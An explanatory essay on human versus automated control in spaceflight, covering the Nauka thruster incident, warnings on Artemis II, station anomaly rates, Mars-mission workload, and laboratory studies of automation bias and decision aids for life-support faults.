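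It is unclear how much of this response was automatic. According to live commentary quoted in Wccftech's *Astronauts Receive Small Scare As Space Station Accidentally Loses Orientation*, Zvezda detected the drift and began to counter it. Oberg thinks the response was probably mostly or entirely automatic, but the NZ Herald article says that "the crew" fired Zvezda's thrusters.

Odyssey, a contractor, says two of its engineers on duty in Houston led the work to reconfigure the station for thruster control. Some thruster firings can damage the station if its equipment is in the wrong position. The accounts are compatible if people prepared the station and chose which vehicle's thrusters to use, while software timed the individual firings. The accounts do not show that anyone flew the station by hand.

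The recovery also depended on the Russian computers that command the station's thrusters. Those computers had failed in June 2007 during a Shuttle visit, according to *ISS Contingency Attitude Control Recovery Method for Loss of Automatic Thruster Control*. Without automatic thruster control, the station could not have regained its attitude after the Shuttle left. A similar failure in 2021 would have removed the station's main means of countering Nauka's thrust.

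As the station turned, its high-speed antenna stopped pointing at NASA's relay satellites, and contact dropped out twice, for four minutes and then for seven. Scoville's declaration of a spacecraft emergency brought in additional ground antennas. NASA's Flight Dynamics Facility had received a request for contingency support two days before the docking, according to the agency's *Multipurpose Logistics Module (MLM) Emergency*.

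### How the firing stopped

SpaceNews reported on the day of the incident that Russian controllers had turned off Nauka's thrusters, but Scoville said that they "petered out" after about 15 minutes and that he did not know why. Odyssey gives the time as about 20 minutes. Astronomy's *International Space Station saved from out-of-control spin* (2021), Smithsonian Magazine and Prokop all say that Nauka ran out of propellant.

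The timing makes it more likely that the firing ended because the propellant ran out. Even if the firing lasted 20 minutes, it ended at about 12:54 p.m., roughly 50 minutes before the ground pass that Scoville described. After Progress had taken over, the live commentary still described that pass as upcoming and gave its purpose as disabling the thrusters to prevent another firing. NASA's station manager, Joel Montalbano, later said that Russian controllers had "inhibited" the thrusters. SpaceNews may have treated this precaution as the action that ended the firing.

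Once Nauka's thrusters stopped firing, the other thrusters could halt the rotation. The station had regained attitude control by 1:29 p.m., 47 minutes after losing it. Nauka's thrusters might have fired for longer if the module had carried more fuel. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a programming mistake earlier in its flight had wasted fuel and left enough for only one docking attempt.

The rotation peaked at 0.56 degrees a second, slow enough that the astronauts noticed almost no change inside. If it had taken 15 minutes to reach that rate and had kept growing at the same pace for all 70 minutes, the station would have been turning at about 2.6 degrees a second. The outward load on its structure, which rises with the square of the rotation rate, would have been about 22 times the actual peak. This is a rough upper estimate, because the Progress thrusters would have continued to resist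 the rotation.

A small capsule can spin up much faster than the far more massive space station, which leaves its crew less time to respond. In 1966 a stuck thruster spun Gemini 8 at up to 300 degrees a second, according to Astronomy, and David Scott feared that he and Neil Armstrong would pass out. They stopped the spin with a separate set of thrusters meant for re-entry, which forced them to end the mission early.

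### Confusing reports and remaining risk

NASA first said the station had tilted by 45 degrees, a figure from an early moment when Nauka's thrusters were still firing. Five days later, NASA revised the total to about 540 degrees. The station had turned backwards one and a half times and stopped upside down, then made a half turn forwards to its original position.

Graphs of the telemetry were also misleading. Engineers often describe attitude by the angles of pitch, yaw and roll. When pitch reaches 90 degrees, changes in yaw and roll describe the same rotation, a condition called gimbal lock. The yaw and roll values can then jump even though the vehicle is turning smoothly. Oberg says some early animations based on the data showed violent swings in several directions, when the station had made a simple rotation.

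NASA said that the crew were never in danger. CosmoQuest's *Russia Plays Pinball With ISS and Scores TILT* (2021) reports that the docked Soyuz and Dragon capsules were powered up and could have left with the crew within minutes. Neither agency found immediate damage to the station, but Krikalev said that the firings had put extra loads on the solar arrays' drives and frames, and that specialists would need to study the effects.

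Oberg's strongest criticism is that NASA allowed a module with powerful thrusters to dock when nobody on the station could disarm it quickly. During ATV approaches, by contrast, the station's crew could command the ship to stop or move away. Those commands would not have solved Nauka's problem, which arose after docking, when moving away was the wrong response. The crew needed a separate way to shut off the module's thrusters as soon as the latches had closed.

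### When manual control helped

These cases suggest that human intervention works best when the fault leaves people with reliable information and working controls. The Apollo 10 crew had both. On Soyuz TM-5, Lyakhov could see that the burn had stopped but could not override the computer for long enough. At Mir, Tsibliyev could control the ship but had poor information about its motion.

People can recover control only if they have enough time to act. Even with better displays, the MS-10 crew would not have had time to diagnose the broken booster and start the abort themselves. Whether ground teams can help also depends on the time available. On TM-5, they had a day to replace the software, but Nauka's thrusters stopped before they could send the module a command.

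Seven cases cannot show whether people or automation are generally more reliable. Everyone aboard survived all seven, so the comparison leaves out failures that neither people nor automation could stop. In 1971, for example, a valve opened as Soyuz 11 prepared to enter the atmosphere, and the cabin lost its air. The three cosmonauts apparently tried to close the leak by hand but died before they could finish. A comparison of success rates would also need to include the many ordinary flights on which software corrected a small error before anyone noticed.

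### Manual flying on Artemis II

Artemis II's crew tested manual control of Orion before they needed it. On the evening of their launch, 1 April 2026, they separated Orion from the rocket's spent upper stage and used the stage as a target, with no contact planned. Victor Glover, the pilot, approached the end of the stage and then moved around to its side, where engineers had fixed a docking target.

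Glover assessed how Orion responded to the hand controller and how well the docking camera showed small movements. Astronomy's *Artemis 2 launch coverage* (2026) quotes him describing roll as "very, very slow", while pitch and yaw responded quickly. Sideways and forward movements were precise and well balanced. Firing the thrusters felt like driving on a gravel road, which was gentler than he had expected. The camera's picture was better than the simulator's, and he tried different zoom settings to find the most comfortable view.

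These observations can help engineers improve the simulator and prepare crews for docking. They are weaker evidence about recovery from a failure, because the test used a healthy ship with a working camera and a cooperative target. A pilot who can fly precisely under those conditions might still struggle with failed thrusters or a wrong range reading. Starliner had also handled well until several of its thrusters failed.

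NASA had planned a third and final piloting test for 8 April, during the return from the Moon, but mission managers cancelled it to make room for a propulsion test. According to Starlust's *Artemis II mission update*, pressure had risen in part of the service module's propulsion system and stopped rising after teams isolated one branch of the pressurization system. They wanted to see how the pressure behaved with that branch available again. Manual flying would have used the thrusters to change Orion's attitude, which could have disturbed the measurements.

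Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026) reports that the purpose was to gather data on a small leak of helium, the gas that pushes propellant towards the engines. The two reports probably concern the same fault, since helium leaking past a closed valve would raise the pressure on the other side. The leak did not threaten the crew's return, but it will require a redesign.

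The cancellation also removed a test of the docking camera, but Artemis II did not need to dock on the way home. The propulsion data would be harder to collect later, because Orion's service module burns up on re-entry and engineers could not inspect the leaking parts after the flight.

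## Operating records of anomalies and false alarms

Histories of spaceflight tend to focus on dramatic recoveries such as Apollo 11's. Operating records also include faults that crews and controllers handled on ordinary days. Because these records cover a known length of time in space, researchers can use them to calculate how often such faults occur, which they cannot do with Prokop's 55 incidents.

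### How often crews have needed urgent help

NASA researchers searched the histories of Apollo and the space station for significant anomalies that needed urgent diagnosis by experts in mission control. Buckland and colleagues report an average of 1.7 a year over the station's life. The rate was 3 to 4 a year during the "burn-in" phase, when a new vehicle's early defects become apparent. On 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on mission control's expertise in real time for at least one significant anomaly.

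The station rates come from a 2021 analysis by Tina Panontin and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center. They counted only anomalies that were significant, urgent and dependent on experts on the ground. This excludes faults that software corrected by itself, problems that astronauts solved alone and slow failures that could wait. The rates therefore measure how often crews needed urgent help, which is less often than equipment breaks. Analysts could also disagree about which faults were urgent.

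If anomalies occur independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

At 1.7 a year, the expected number in 30 days is 1.7 × 30 / 365 = 0.14, which gives a 13% chance of at least one. The second row of the table uses the middle of the range for the station's early years.

| Anomalies per year | 10 days | 30 days | Six months | Two and a half years |
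|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (station average) | 5% | 13% | 57% | 99% |
| 3.5 (station, early years) | 9% | 25% | 83% | More than 99.9% |

At the station's average rate, a crew on a two-and-a-half-year Mars mission should expect about four urgent anomalies and would have an 80% chance of at least three.

The station's rates fit Apollo's record poorly. Even at the higher rate, Apollo's 11 crewed missions, which lasted about 104 days in all, would have had only about one urgent anomaly between them. If each mission's true chance of at least one anomaly was 10 in 11, the Poisson formula implies an average of 2.4 anomalies per mission, or about 90 a year. Eleven missions are a small sample, but even a true chance of 60% would imply about 35 a year.

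Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since the researchers describe the two counts in slightly different words. Apollo crews also went through launch, several engine burns, docking and often a Moon landing in less than two weeks, in spacecraft that had flown only a few times. The station spends most of its time coasting. For a new vehicle, the Apollo records are probably the better guide to the busy phases of a flight, and the station records to the long cruise between them.

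A Mars ship may also not fit the model's assumptions. Its failure rate could rise late in the voyage as parts wear out, because no cargo ship can bring replacements. Failures may cluster if one broken pump overheats several other machines, and a small crew would find three faults in one afternoon much harder to handle than three in a year. Buckland and colleagues add that autonomous systems can reduce or increase the number of anomalies, since even well-made automation adds complexity.

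The danger to the crew depends on how many of these anomalies they fail to resolve. Suppose they fail to resolve 1 in 1,000 with help from Earth and 1 in 100 without it. With an average of 4.25 anomalies on a Mars mission, the chance of a fatal one would be about 1 in 240 with help and 1 in 24 without it. These failure rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Who finds and diagnoses faults

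People on the ground do most of this work for the station. According to Buckland and colleagues, the more than 80 experts on duty have over 600 years of combined experience with its systems, an average of seven to eight years each. They work in the main flight control room, in support rooms and in the Mission Evaluation Room, where engineers investigate failures. Controllers watch the data day and night.

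Astronauts usually cannot see that telemetry, because NASA does not expect them to monitor it. They may first learn of a fault from an alarm or a call from Houston. Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Almost 'All Systems Go' for Artemis 2* describes a screen at an Artemis II rehearsal that listed caution and warning messages, which a computer generated whenever data differed from what the flight plan predicted.

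To diagnose a fault, the engineers propose a cause, work out what else it would affect, and test the idea. They sometimes send test commands to the station without the crew noticing. If a test must be done by hand, they direct an astronaut through it. They then compare possible repairs by risk, benefit, cost and crew time.

Regular cargo flights let the crew install a spare knowing that another will arrive. If the station is losing oxygen, a new supply gives engineers more time to decide what to do. Far from Earth, astronauts would more often have to repair a broken component instead of replacing the whole unit.

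Even the written procedures depend on help from mission control. Astronauts often stop partway through a task and wait for approval while controllers review data, consult fault trees and debate the next step. Near Mars, each pause could last 40 minutes or more.

### A cooling failure on the way to Mars

Parisi and colleagues chose to reconstruct incidents in which a crew needed time-critical action or direction from the ground. Their most detailed reconstruction is of the station's 2013 cooling failure. The table compares the real response with their version for a four-person crew on the way to Mars.

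| Stage | Space station, 2013 | On the way to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| The pump stops | A controller starts the restart procedure at once; the crew carry on with their planned work | The crew sort through about 30 alarms and begin the restart |
| Restart | Controllers carry out and check the steps | One astronaut carries out the steps and a second checks them |
| Protecting other equipment | Other controllers decide what to switch off or move to backup cooling | The remaining two astronauts make these decisions |
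| The loop is still too cold after half an hour | Controllers troubleshoot a valve while engineers search old records and manufacturers' data | The crew test the valve by hand |
| End of the crew's working day | The crew help to switch off equipment | The crew are still managing the fault and exchanging messages with Earth |
| Later | Four shifts of specialists work on the problem for 12 days | Specialists on Earth help with planning and analysis |

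The engineers' records were available only on the ground, so a Mars crew would need to take copies with them.

With a delay of 20 minutes each way, the earliest possible advice from Earth arrives 40 minutes after the shutdown. At about 30 minutes, the crew would find that the loop was still cold. Houston would see this at 50 minutes, and its first reply would reach the ship at 70. By then the crew would have been working on the valve for 40 minutes, and the advice might no longer match the state of the ship.

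All four astronauts would be busy from the first few minutes, so they would have too few people to handle a second fault. Parisi and colleagues call the workload overwhelming for a small crew. However, they assume in their reconstruction that the Mars ship has the station's equipment. A ship designed for the voyage could have software that restarts the pump, or a second loop that can carry the full load. The exercise identifies work that the crew or the ship's systems would have to do, but it does not test whether a trained crew could do it.

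Delays of a few seconds affect work that controllers supervise by live video. At the end of a moonwalk on Apollo 16, controllers watching by video saw loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and told his crewmate to secure them before they caught on something. Later they stopped the astronauts from doing something that would have brought more dust into the cabin.

Parisi and colleagues replayed the exchange about the dust with a six-second delay each way. Because both the picture and Houston's warning would be delayed, the astronauts would have at least 12 seconds to finish the mistake before hearing the warning. A snagged strap or some extra dust is rarely serious, but such damage could build up over a long stay on the Moon.

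### The risk that NASA calls EIHSO

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks 30 risks to people in space. Buckland and colleagues explain that 29 of them, such as the effects of radiation, can leave astronauts less able to function. The other risk is that the crew will be unable to keep their vehicle working.

NASA used to call this the HSIA risk, after "human-systems integration architecture", which means all the people, machines, data and communication links that run a mission. NASA now calls it the EIHSO risk, for "Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations". The new name refers more directly to the problem of crews having to manage more complex operations with less help. NASA's definition covers normal operations as well as emergencies.

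The board ranks each risk by its likelihood and consequences. In 2022 Buckland and colleagues reported that the board rated this risk red, or high, for missions to lunar orbit, the lunar surface and Mars. Parisi and colleagues repeated the red rating for the lunar surface and Mars in 2023. NASA's page on the renamed risk, last updated in September 2025, does not give a rating, so the board may have changed the rating since.

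The board judged that the ground could still handle most malfunctions on lunar missions shorter than 30 days if communication delays were minimal. Urgent anomalies are fairly likely on short missions too, so the red rating mostly reflects the possible consequences for a crew without timely help. The rating is not a probability of losing the crew, so it is not directly comparable with a limit such as 1 in 270.

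### Three warnings on Artemis II

Artemis II lasted less than ten days and stayed close enough to Earth for Houston to help within seconds, except while Orion was behind the Moon. The board considered missions of this kind manageable, but the crew still had to interpret several alarming messages.

The first alarm came on 2 April 2026, the day after launch, when the Artemis II crew received a warning of a suspected cabin leak fifteen minutes before the burn to leave Earth orbit. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026) gives the planned start of the burn as 7:49 p.m. Eastern Daylight Time, with Orion's main engine firing for 5 minutes and 49 seconds. In *Cabin leak suspected*, Dobrijevic (2026) reports that Victor Glover described the warning and said that receiving it five minutes later could have changed everything.

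Notebookcheck's *Artemis II proceeds with Moon flight despite unexpected alarm* reports that the crew and Houston checked the cabin's pressures and temperatures and found them normal. Flight director Judd Frieling later called the warning a "false indication", according to LADbible, and the burn went ahead.

An environmental sensor with a cautious limit may have caused the alarm. In *As Artemis II zooms to the Moon, everything seems to be going swimmingly* (2026), Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, attributes false alarms from various cabin sensors to conservative limits, which NASA intends to adjust.

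A pressure check takes time to rule out a leak. Suppose the cabin is at 100 kilopascals, about sea-level pressure, and controllers can reliably detect a drop of 0.5 kilopascals. A leak of 0.1 kilopascals a minute would be detectable after five minutes. A leak of 0.03 a minute would lower the pressure by only 0.45 in 15 minutes, too little to detect before the burn. Yet at that rate the cabin would lose all its air in a little over two days. If a regulator replaced the lost air automatically, the pressure would not fall at all, and controllers would have to look for an unexpected flow of gas instead.

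The crew had some protection against a slow leak, because the burn did not immediately commit them to the full trip. LADbible says Orion could still turn around for the first few hours, after which the route around the Moon would be the quicker way home. The slow leak in the example would lower the pressure by 3.6 kilopascals in two hours, which controllers would easily notice. Infobae's *Fue más asombroso de lo esperado* (2026), based on a NASA podcast with Reid Wiseman and Christina Koch, reports that the crew had prepared for an emergency return. Before the main burns, Wiseman, the commander, kept in mind the option of going home if something failed.

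A smoke alarm went off aboard Orion on the next-to-last day of the Artemis II mission, about 80,000 miles (129,000 kilometres) from Earth. Wiseman said at the crew's news conference that the alarm automatically shut down the ventilation (CNN, *Artemis II Astronauts Hold News Conference on Moon Mission*, 2026). Scientific American's *After their historic moon mission, NASA's Artemis II astronauts say thank you* also describes the shutdown. Wiseman found it tense but not frightening, and the crew restored the affected systems within a few minutes. He mentioned no fire and did not explain what had triggered the detector.

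Stopping the fans deprives a fire of fresh air and slows the spread of smoke. If the alarm is false, the crew can turn the fans back on. The fans should not stay off for long, because in weightlessness exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a person's head, and some electronics need moving air to stay cool. The automatic shutdown was quick and reversible, and it gave people a few minutes to investigate.

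Wiseman said the crew had agreed before launch on a rule of "no fast hands", meaning they would look at what the spacecraft was reporting, listen to Houston and decide together. The rule suited these alarms because the crew did not have to act quickly. It would not suit a failing rocket, and near Mars the crew would have to apply it without waiting for Houston.

The third warning, which came while the crew were supposed to be asleep, suggested that Orion was leaking propellant. According to *Scare on the Moon*, the crew reviewed the telemetry for a few minutes and ruled out a dangerous leak. Wiseman said afterwards that patience is often the most important thing. The account does not identify the sensor behind the warning.

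Perfil's *El comandante Reid Weisman reveló que Artemis II afrontó "un problema muy serio"* (2026) makes the event sound worse, reporting that Wiseman referred to a leak in the propulsion system of the European Service Module, the part of Orion that carries the main engine. The two reports may describe different problems, since Orion had a helium leak in that module. According to The Space Review, NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, told reporters that the helium was leaking about ten times as fast as it had on the ground. The article also says that none of the mission's problems threatened the crew.

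The table compares what a mistake could have cost in each case.

| Warning | Time to assess | Cost of reacting to a false alarm | Cost of ignoring a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabin leak | Less than 15 minutes | A delayed or cancelled trip to the Moon | Up to eight days in a leaking capsule |
| Smoke | A few minutes | A short loss of ventilation | A fire in the cabin |
| Propellant leak | A few minutes | Loss of healthy thrusters, if the crew closed their valves | Too little propellant to steer home |

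The leak warning before the burn was the hardest to handle because the crew had a deadline, and either ignoring a real leak or acting on a false alarm could have had serious consequences. Controllers in Houston could help because they saw the cabin data almost immediately. With a round-trip delay of 40 minutes, their answer would have arrived about 25 minutes after the engine was due to start.

These events are not enough to calculate a false alarm rate for Orion, because they are only the warnings that the crew and officials chose to talk about. Hu mentioned others without describing each one. The events do show that a ten-day flight can produce several warnings that need attention but turn out to be harmless. A crew's workload depends on both these warnings and urgent anomalies, which average fewer than two a year in the station's record.

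### The 2015 ammonia alarm

The space station has had longer false alarms. Its outside cooling loops carry ammonia, and heat exchangers transfer heat from water loops inside the cabin to the ammonia. If an exchanger cracks, toxic ammonia can enter the water and then the air. An ammonia loop that gets too cold can freeze the water and crack the exchanger, which is one reason controllers took the low temperatures of 2013 seriously.

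On 14 January 2015, controllers saw the pressure rise in a water loop on the International Space Station and then in the cabin, as it would if ammonia were leaking in. NASA announced that day that the six people aboard had put on masks, moved into the Russian segment, which does not use ammonia for cooling, and closed the hatch behind them. Controllers switched off less important equipment in the American segment.

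Controllers traced the warning to an error in a relay computer, one of the units that pass sensor data and commands around the station. They restarted it, and the error cleared. About 11 hours after the first signs of trouble, astronauts went back in wearing masks and found no ammonia.

Two measurements had pointed to a leak, but if both passed through the same faulty computer, the second added little evidence. An air sample taken by hand was a better check because it did not depend on that computer.

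Leaving was still the right decision, because the crew lost most of a day's work to the false alarm, while staying during a real leak could have killed them. They could also shelter in another segment with a separate cooling system, and they had their Soyuz capsules for a return to Earth. A small ship on its way to Mars may have no second segment, so its crew would need a quick, independent test of the air even more.

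### Planning for known risks

The response in 2015 went smoothly because NASA had planned for an ammonia leak and trained the crew for it. But thorough planning can also lead people to presume that all the risks are known, according to a NASA resilience study completed in 2017 and published in 2025, which drew on interviews with station staff. They may then treat an unfamiliar fault as if an existing procedure covered it, or stop looking for a cause once one explanation seems to fit.

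Interviews can show how people think about their work, but not how often this presumption delays a diagnosis. The study also describes the station before Dragon began carrying crews in 2020 and Nauka arrived in 2021. The study's warning is still relevant to Mars missions because Parisi and colleagues expect the most dangerous anomalies to be urgent ones of unknown origin, which no single procedure will resolve.

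## Experiments with people using imperfect automation

In a simulator, researchers can give people a wrong diagnosis to see whether they follow it, which nobody would do to a real crew. They can also repeat the same fault with a better automated aid, a worse one or none. Several groups have used a simulated life-support system for these experiments.

### Faults in a simulated life-support system

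Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) asked people to manage faults in a system that controlled a spacecraft's air. Software helped them at one of three levels. At the low level, it offered a guide to finding the fault. At the medium level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery. At the high level, it also carried out the recovery if the person approved or did not veto it. In a tenth of the trials, the help failed completely.

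While the software worked, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported less workload. When it failed, the time they took to identify a fault increased more at the medium level of automation than at the high level, which surprised the researchers. Records of which readings people had looked at suggested that this was because those who did not have to carry out repairs had used the spare time to study the faults.

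Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a later version of the simulation called AutoCAMS. It regulates oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule, and nine malfunctions can occur, such as a blocked valve or a defective sensor. When an alarm came on, participants had to find the cause and order the right repair. The repair took 60 seconds, during which the participant or the automation had to keep the air within limits. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appeared.

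The 56 participants were engineering students, split into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. Each of the others had a different version of the aid, which gave either a diagnosis, a diagnosis with recommended actions, or a diagnosis followed by an automatic repair once the student confirmed it. After a day of training, everyone worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each, and no one had the aid in the first or last block. The researchers warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them to check its diagnoses. It diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the nineteenth incorrectly.

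| Result | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis and automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 143 seconds | 138 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

In the first block, the groups chose the right repair on the first attempt for 81% to 87% of faults. Correct advice raised this to nearly 100%, while the group without an aid reached 91% through practice.

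Students with automatic repair identified faults more than seven seconds faster than the others, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. They accepted the advice sooner, and on the most complicated faults they skipped more of the checks. Lorenz and colleagues found the reverse, which may be because the two simulations had different rules. In the 2002 experiment, the most automated aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so people gained nothing by hurrying. In AutoCAMS, the repair started as soon as the student confirmed it. Manzey and colleagues also point to strong practice effects in the earlier experiment. If the waiting time explains the difference, designers could encourage checking by adding a short compulsory delay when the crew has time for one.

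### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following automation when it is wrong. In AutoCAMS, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. With so few students, the true share who would follow the wrong advice could be from about 29% to 58%, and the differences between the three aids are too small to interpret.

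Of these 18 students, 11 opened every reading they needed to expose the error and still ordered the wrong repair. Only the other seven had not bothered to check. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the data did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspect that many of those who missed it looked at the numbers without taking them in. A procedure that only required opening the right displays would not have helped the 11 who had already done so. It might work better to have astronauts state the value they expect before they look.

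A second experiment, with 88 students, tested this suspicion. The students used the aid with automatic repair and received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one. Half of them had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the student had checked and what the readings had shown. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can follow wrong advice because they skip checks, notice contradictory data but discount it, or look at the data without processing it. One failure of the aid also affected the students more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

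The kind of failure people experience in training also affects which failures they notice later. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a similar task. Some experienced faults that the alarm missed, while others were only told that this could happen. Experiencing missed faults made people better at noticing them later, but no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues cite two experiments in which the share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis was 21% and 75%.

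Wrong advice from an automated aid does more harm than no advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, people used a reliable aid for several trials until it either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. Those who lost the aid took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while those who received the wrong answer lost far more accuracy. People notice when an aid goes silent and start solving the problem themselves. Prokop's distinction between silent software and erroneous output therefore applies to advice as well as to thruster commands.

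In another AutoCAMS experiment, 32 engineering students worked once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. When short of sleep, they used the aid more carefully and were less prone to over-rely on it. However, they did worse on the secondary tasks and were more likely to struggle when they had to work without the aid again. A tired crew might therefore manage one fault well but overlook something else.

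### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance, the opposite mistake, is harder to see because a person who overrules an aid appears to be exercising judgement. Suppose an aid diagnoses 95 of 100 faults correctly. Its user overrules it 13 times, correcting three of its five mistakes but rejecting ten correct diagnoses. The user has caught most of the aid's errors, yet together they are right only 88 times, seven fewer than the aid alone.

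In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, people working with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure made their decisions worse, and the aid reduced this effect only if it gave its advice after they had made their own assessment. *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation* describes a detection task in which one system was significantly better than its users at telling signals from noise, but the users were about as confident in themselves as in the system.

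Experienced people may be more likely to rely too little on software. In a simulated mission to support ground troops from the air, 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots chose between advice from a person and from an AI system. Both groups preferred the person even when the two sources were equally reliable, and the operational pilots had the stronger preference. Astronauts, many of whom are pilots, might share this preference.

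### Losing manual skill

In the last block of the first AutoCAMS experiment, the students again worked without the aid. Those who had received only a diagnosis, or a diagnosis and recommended actions, kept the oxygen level steadier than they had in the first block. Those who had used automatic repair did slightly worse than before. They had missed about two hours of practice at controlling the system by hand. All three groups diagnosed faults as well as before, perhaps because they had kept checking the aid's diagnoses.

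Manzey and colleagues call this evidence of skill loss weak, and the decline may have little relevance to astronauts who have trained for years. A different experiment suggests that well-learned skills can survive long breaks. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people extensively on a complex control task and retested 17 of them after eight months without practice, about the length of a flight to Mars. The researchers expected a general decline but did not find one, though when faults were complex, people concentrated more on the main task at the expense of the others.

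A lunar landing leaves much less time to recover a rusty skill. A lander 50 metres up and descending at 2 metres a second reaches the ground in 25 seconds, about as long as the students took to identify a fault when their aid was working. The pilot may also take over only some of the controls, as Neil Armstrong did when he steered Apollo 11's lander while the computer controlled the throttle. If the AutoCAMS result applies to landings, a pilot who always practises in that mode would stay good at steering but not at managing the thrust. Simulated landings would need to give the pilot each combination of controls that the real lander could hand over, at the heights where that could happen.

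### The 70% estimate

In a 2007 synthesis of earlier research, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated that people perform worse with an aid than without it when the aid is right less than about 70% of the time. They took 35 results from 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose problems. For each result, they compared people's performance with and without the aid and related the difference to how often the aid was right. A straight line fitted to these points crossed from harm to benefit at about 70% reliability.

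*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the limit at around 75% reliability, and adds that people may keep relying on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it, often because they are busy with something else.

The limit depends on how well people perform alone, as the AutoCAMS results show. Students without an aid were right about 91% of faults. Students with one were right nearly every time the aid was, and about 57% of the time when it was wrong, assuming that everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis found the correct one. If the aid is right with probability r, then

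accuracy with the aid = r + (1 − r) × 0.57

This equals 91% when r is about 79%, so an aid less reliable than that would have made these students less accurate than they were on their own. If they had been right only 75% of the time without the aid and nothing else had changed, this threshold would have been about 42%. The calculation assumes that people keep following wrong advice as often as they did the first time, but repeated errors would make them more suspicious.

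Breaking even is also a low standard for a spacecraft. Judging by the station's record, a crew on a Mars mission should expect about four urgent anomalies. If they followed wrong advice as often as the students did, they would have about a 42% chance of making at least one wrong repair because of it with an aid that is right 70% of the time, and about a 2% chance with one that is right 99% of the time. Whether even a 2% chance is acceptable depends on what a wrong repair would do to the ship.

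A single reliability figure also does not distinguish false alarms from missed faults. If one check in 1,000 coincides with a real fault, an aid that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because it misses every fault. The 70% estimate is an average across varied experiments, most of which had no deadly consequences. It cannot determine when a crew should act on an uncertain alarm, which depends on comparing the consequences of acting on a false alarm with those of ignoring a real fault.

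### More automation and recovery from its failure

Engineers can also vary how much of a task they automate. Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments on this question in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the systems in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If no results are tied,

correlation = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

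Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people perform worst with low and best with medium. Performance rises with automation in two of the three pairs of levels and falls in the third, so the correlation is (2 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. A correlation of +1 means that the measure always rises with more automation, and −1 means that it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
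|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tends to improve routine performance but make it harder for people to recover when the automation fails. A simulation of robotic-arm control by Li, Wickens and colleagues is the clearest of the 18 cases. The more automated versions improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of what was going on.

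These correlations show the direction of an effect, not its size. A fault that takes ten seconds longer to fix and one that takes ten minutes longer could both produce a value of −1. The analysis also counts statistically insignificant differences as ties, so small experiments tend to pull the averages towards zero.

The meta-analysis's best-known conclusion is that the harm grows sharply when automation goes beyond analysing information and starts to choose actions. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with manual recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six measured manual recovery, and both were AutoCAMS experiments from the same Berlin laboratory. In the 2012 experiment, students who received recommended actions recovered as well as those who received only a diagnosis. Recovery was worse when the aid also carried out the repair. The sleep experiment compared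 diagnosis alone with automatic repair, with no group in between. Both results fit at least as well with the harm growing when automation starts to carry out actions, rather than when it starts to choose them.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex technology is fundamentally different from simple technology, and its behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They prefer to derive design principles from observations of complex work. Their objection is a good reason not to use a table of correlations to set an Orion display's level of automation, but a weaker reason to ignore a mistake that 18 of 42 trained people made, since a more complex ship seems unlikely to make wrong advice easier to spot.

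### Daphne-AT in the laboratory and in a simulated mission

Daphne-AT is a virtual assistant that engineers at Texas A&M University built to help astronauts with life-support faults. It watches telemetry, warns of abnormal values, suggests causes and finds the matching procedure. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, tested it on 12 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and an average age of about 25. Each had to resolve five faults with the assistant and five without it.

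With the Daphne-AT assistant, participants resolved an average of 4.1 of the five faults, compared with 2.7 without it. Their workload scores fell from 66.0 to 45.5, and more than 70% considered the assistant reliable and trustworthy. Each person worked both with and without the assistant, which makes the result more convincing than the small sample suggests.

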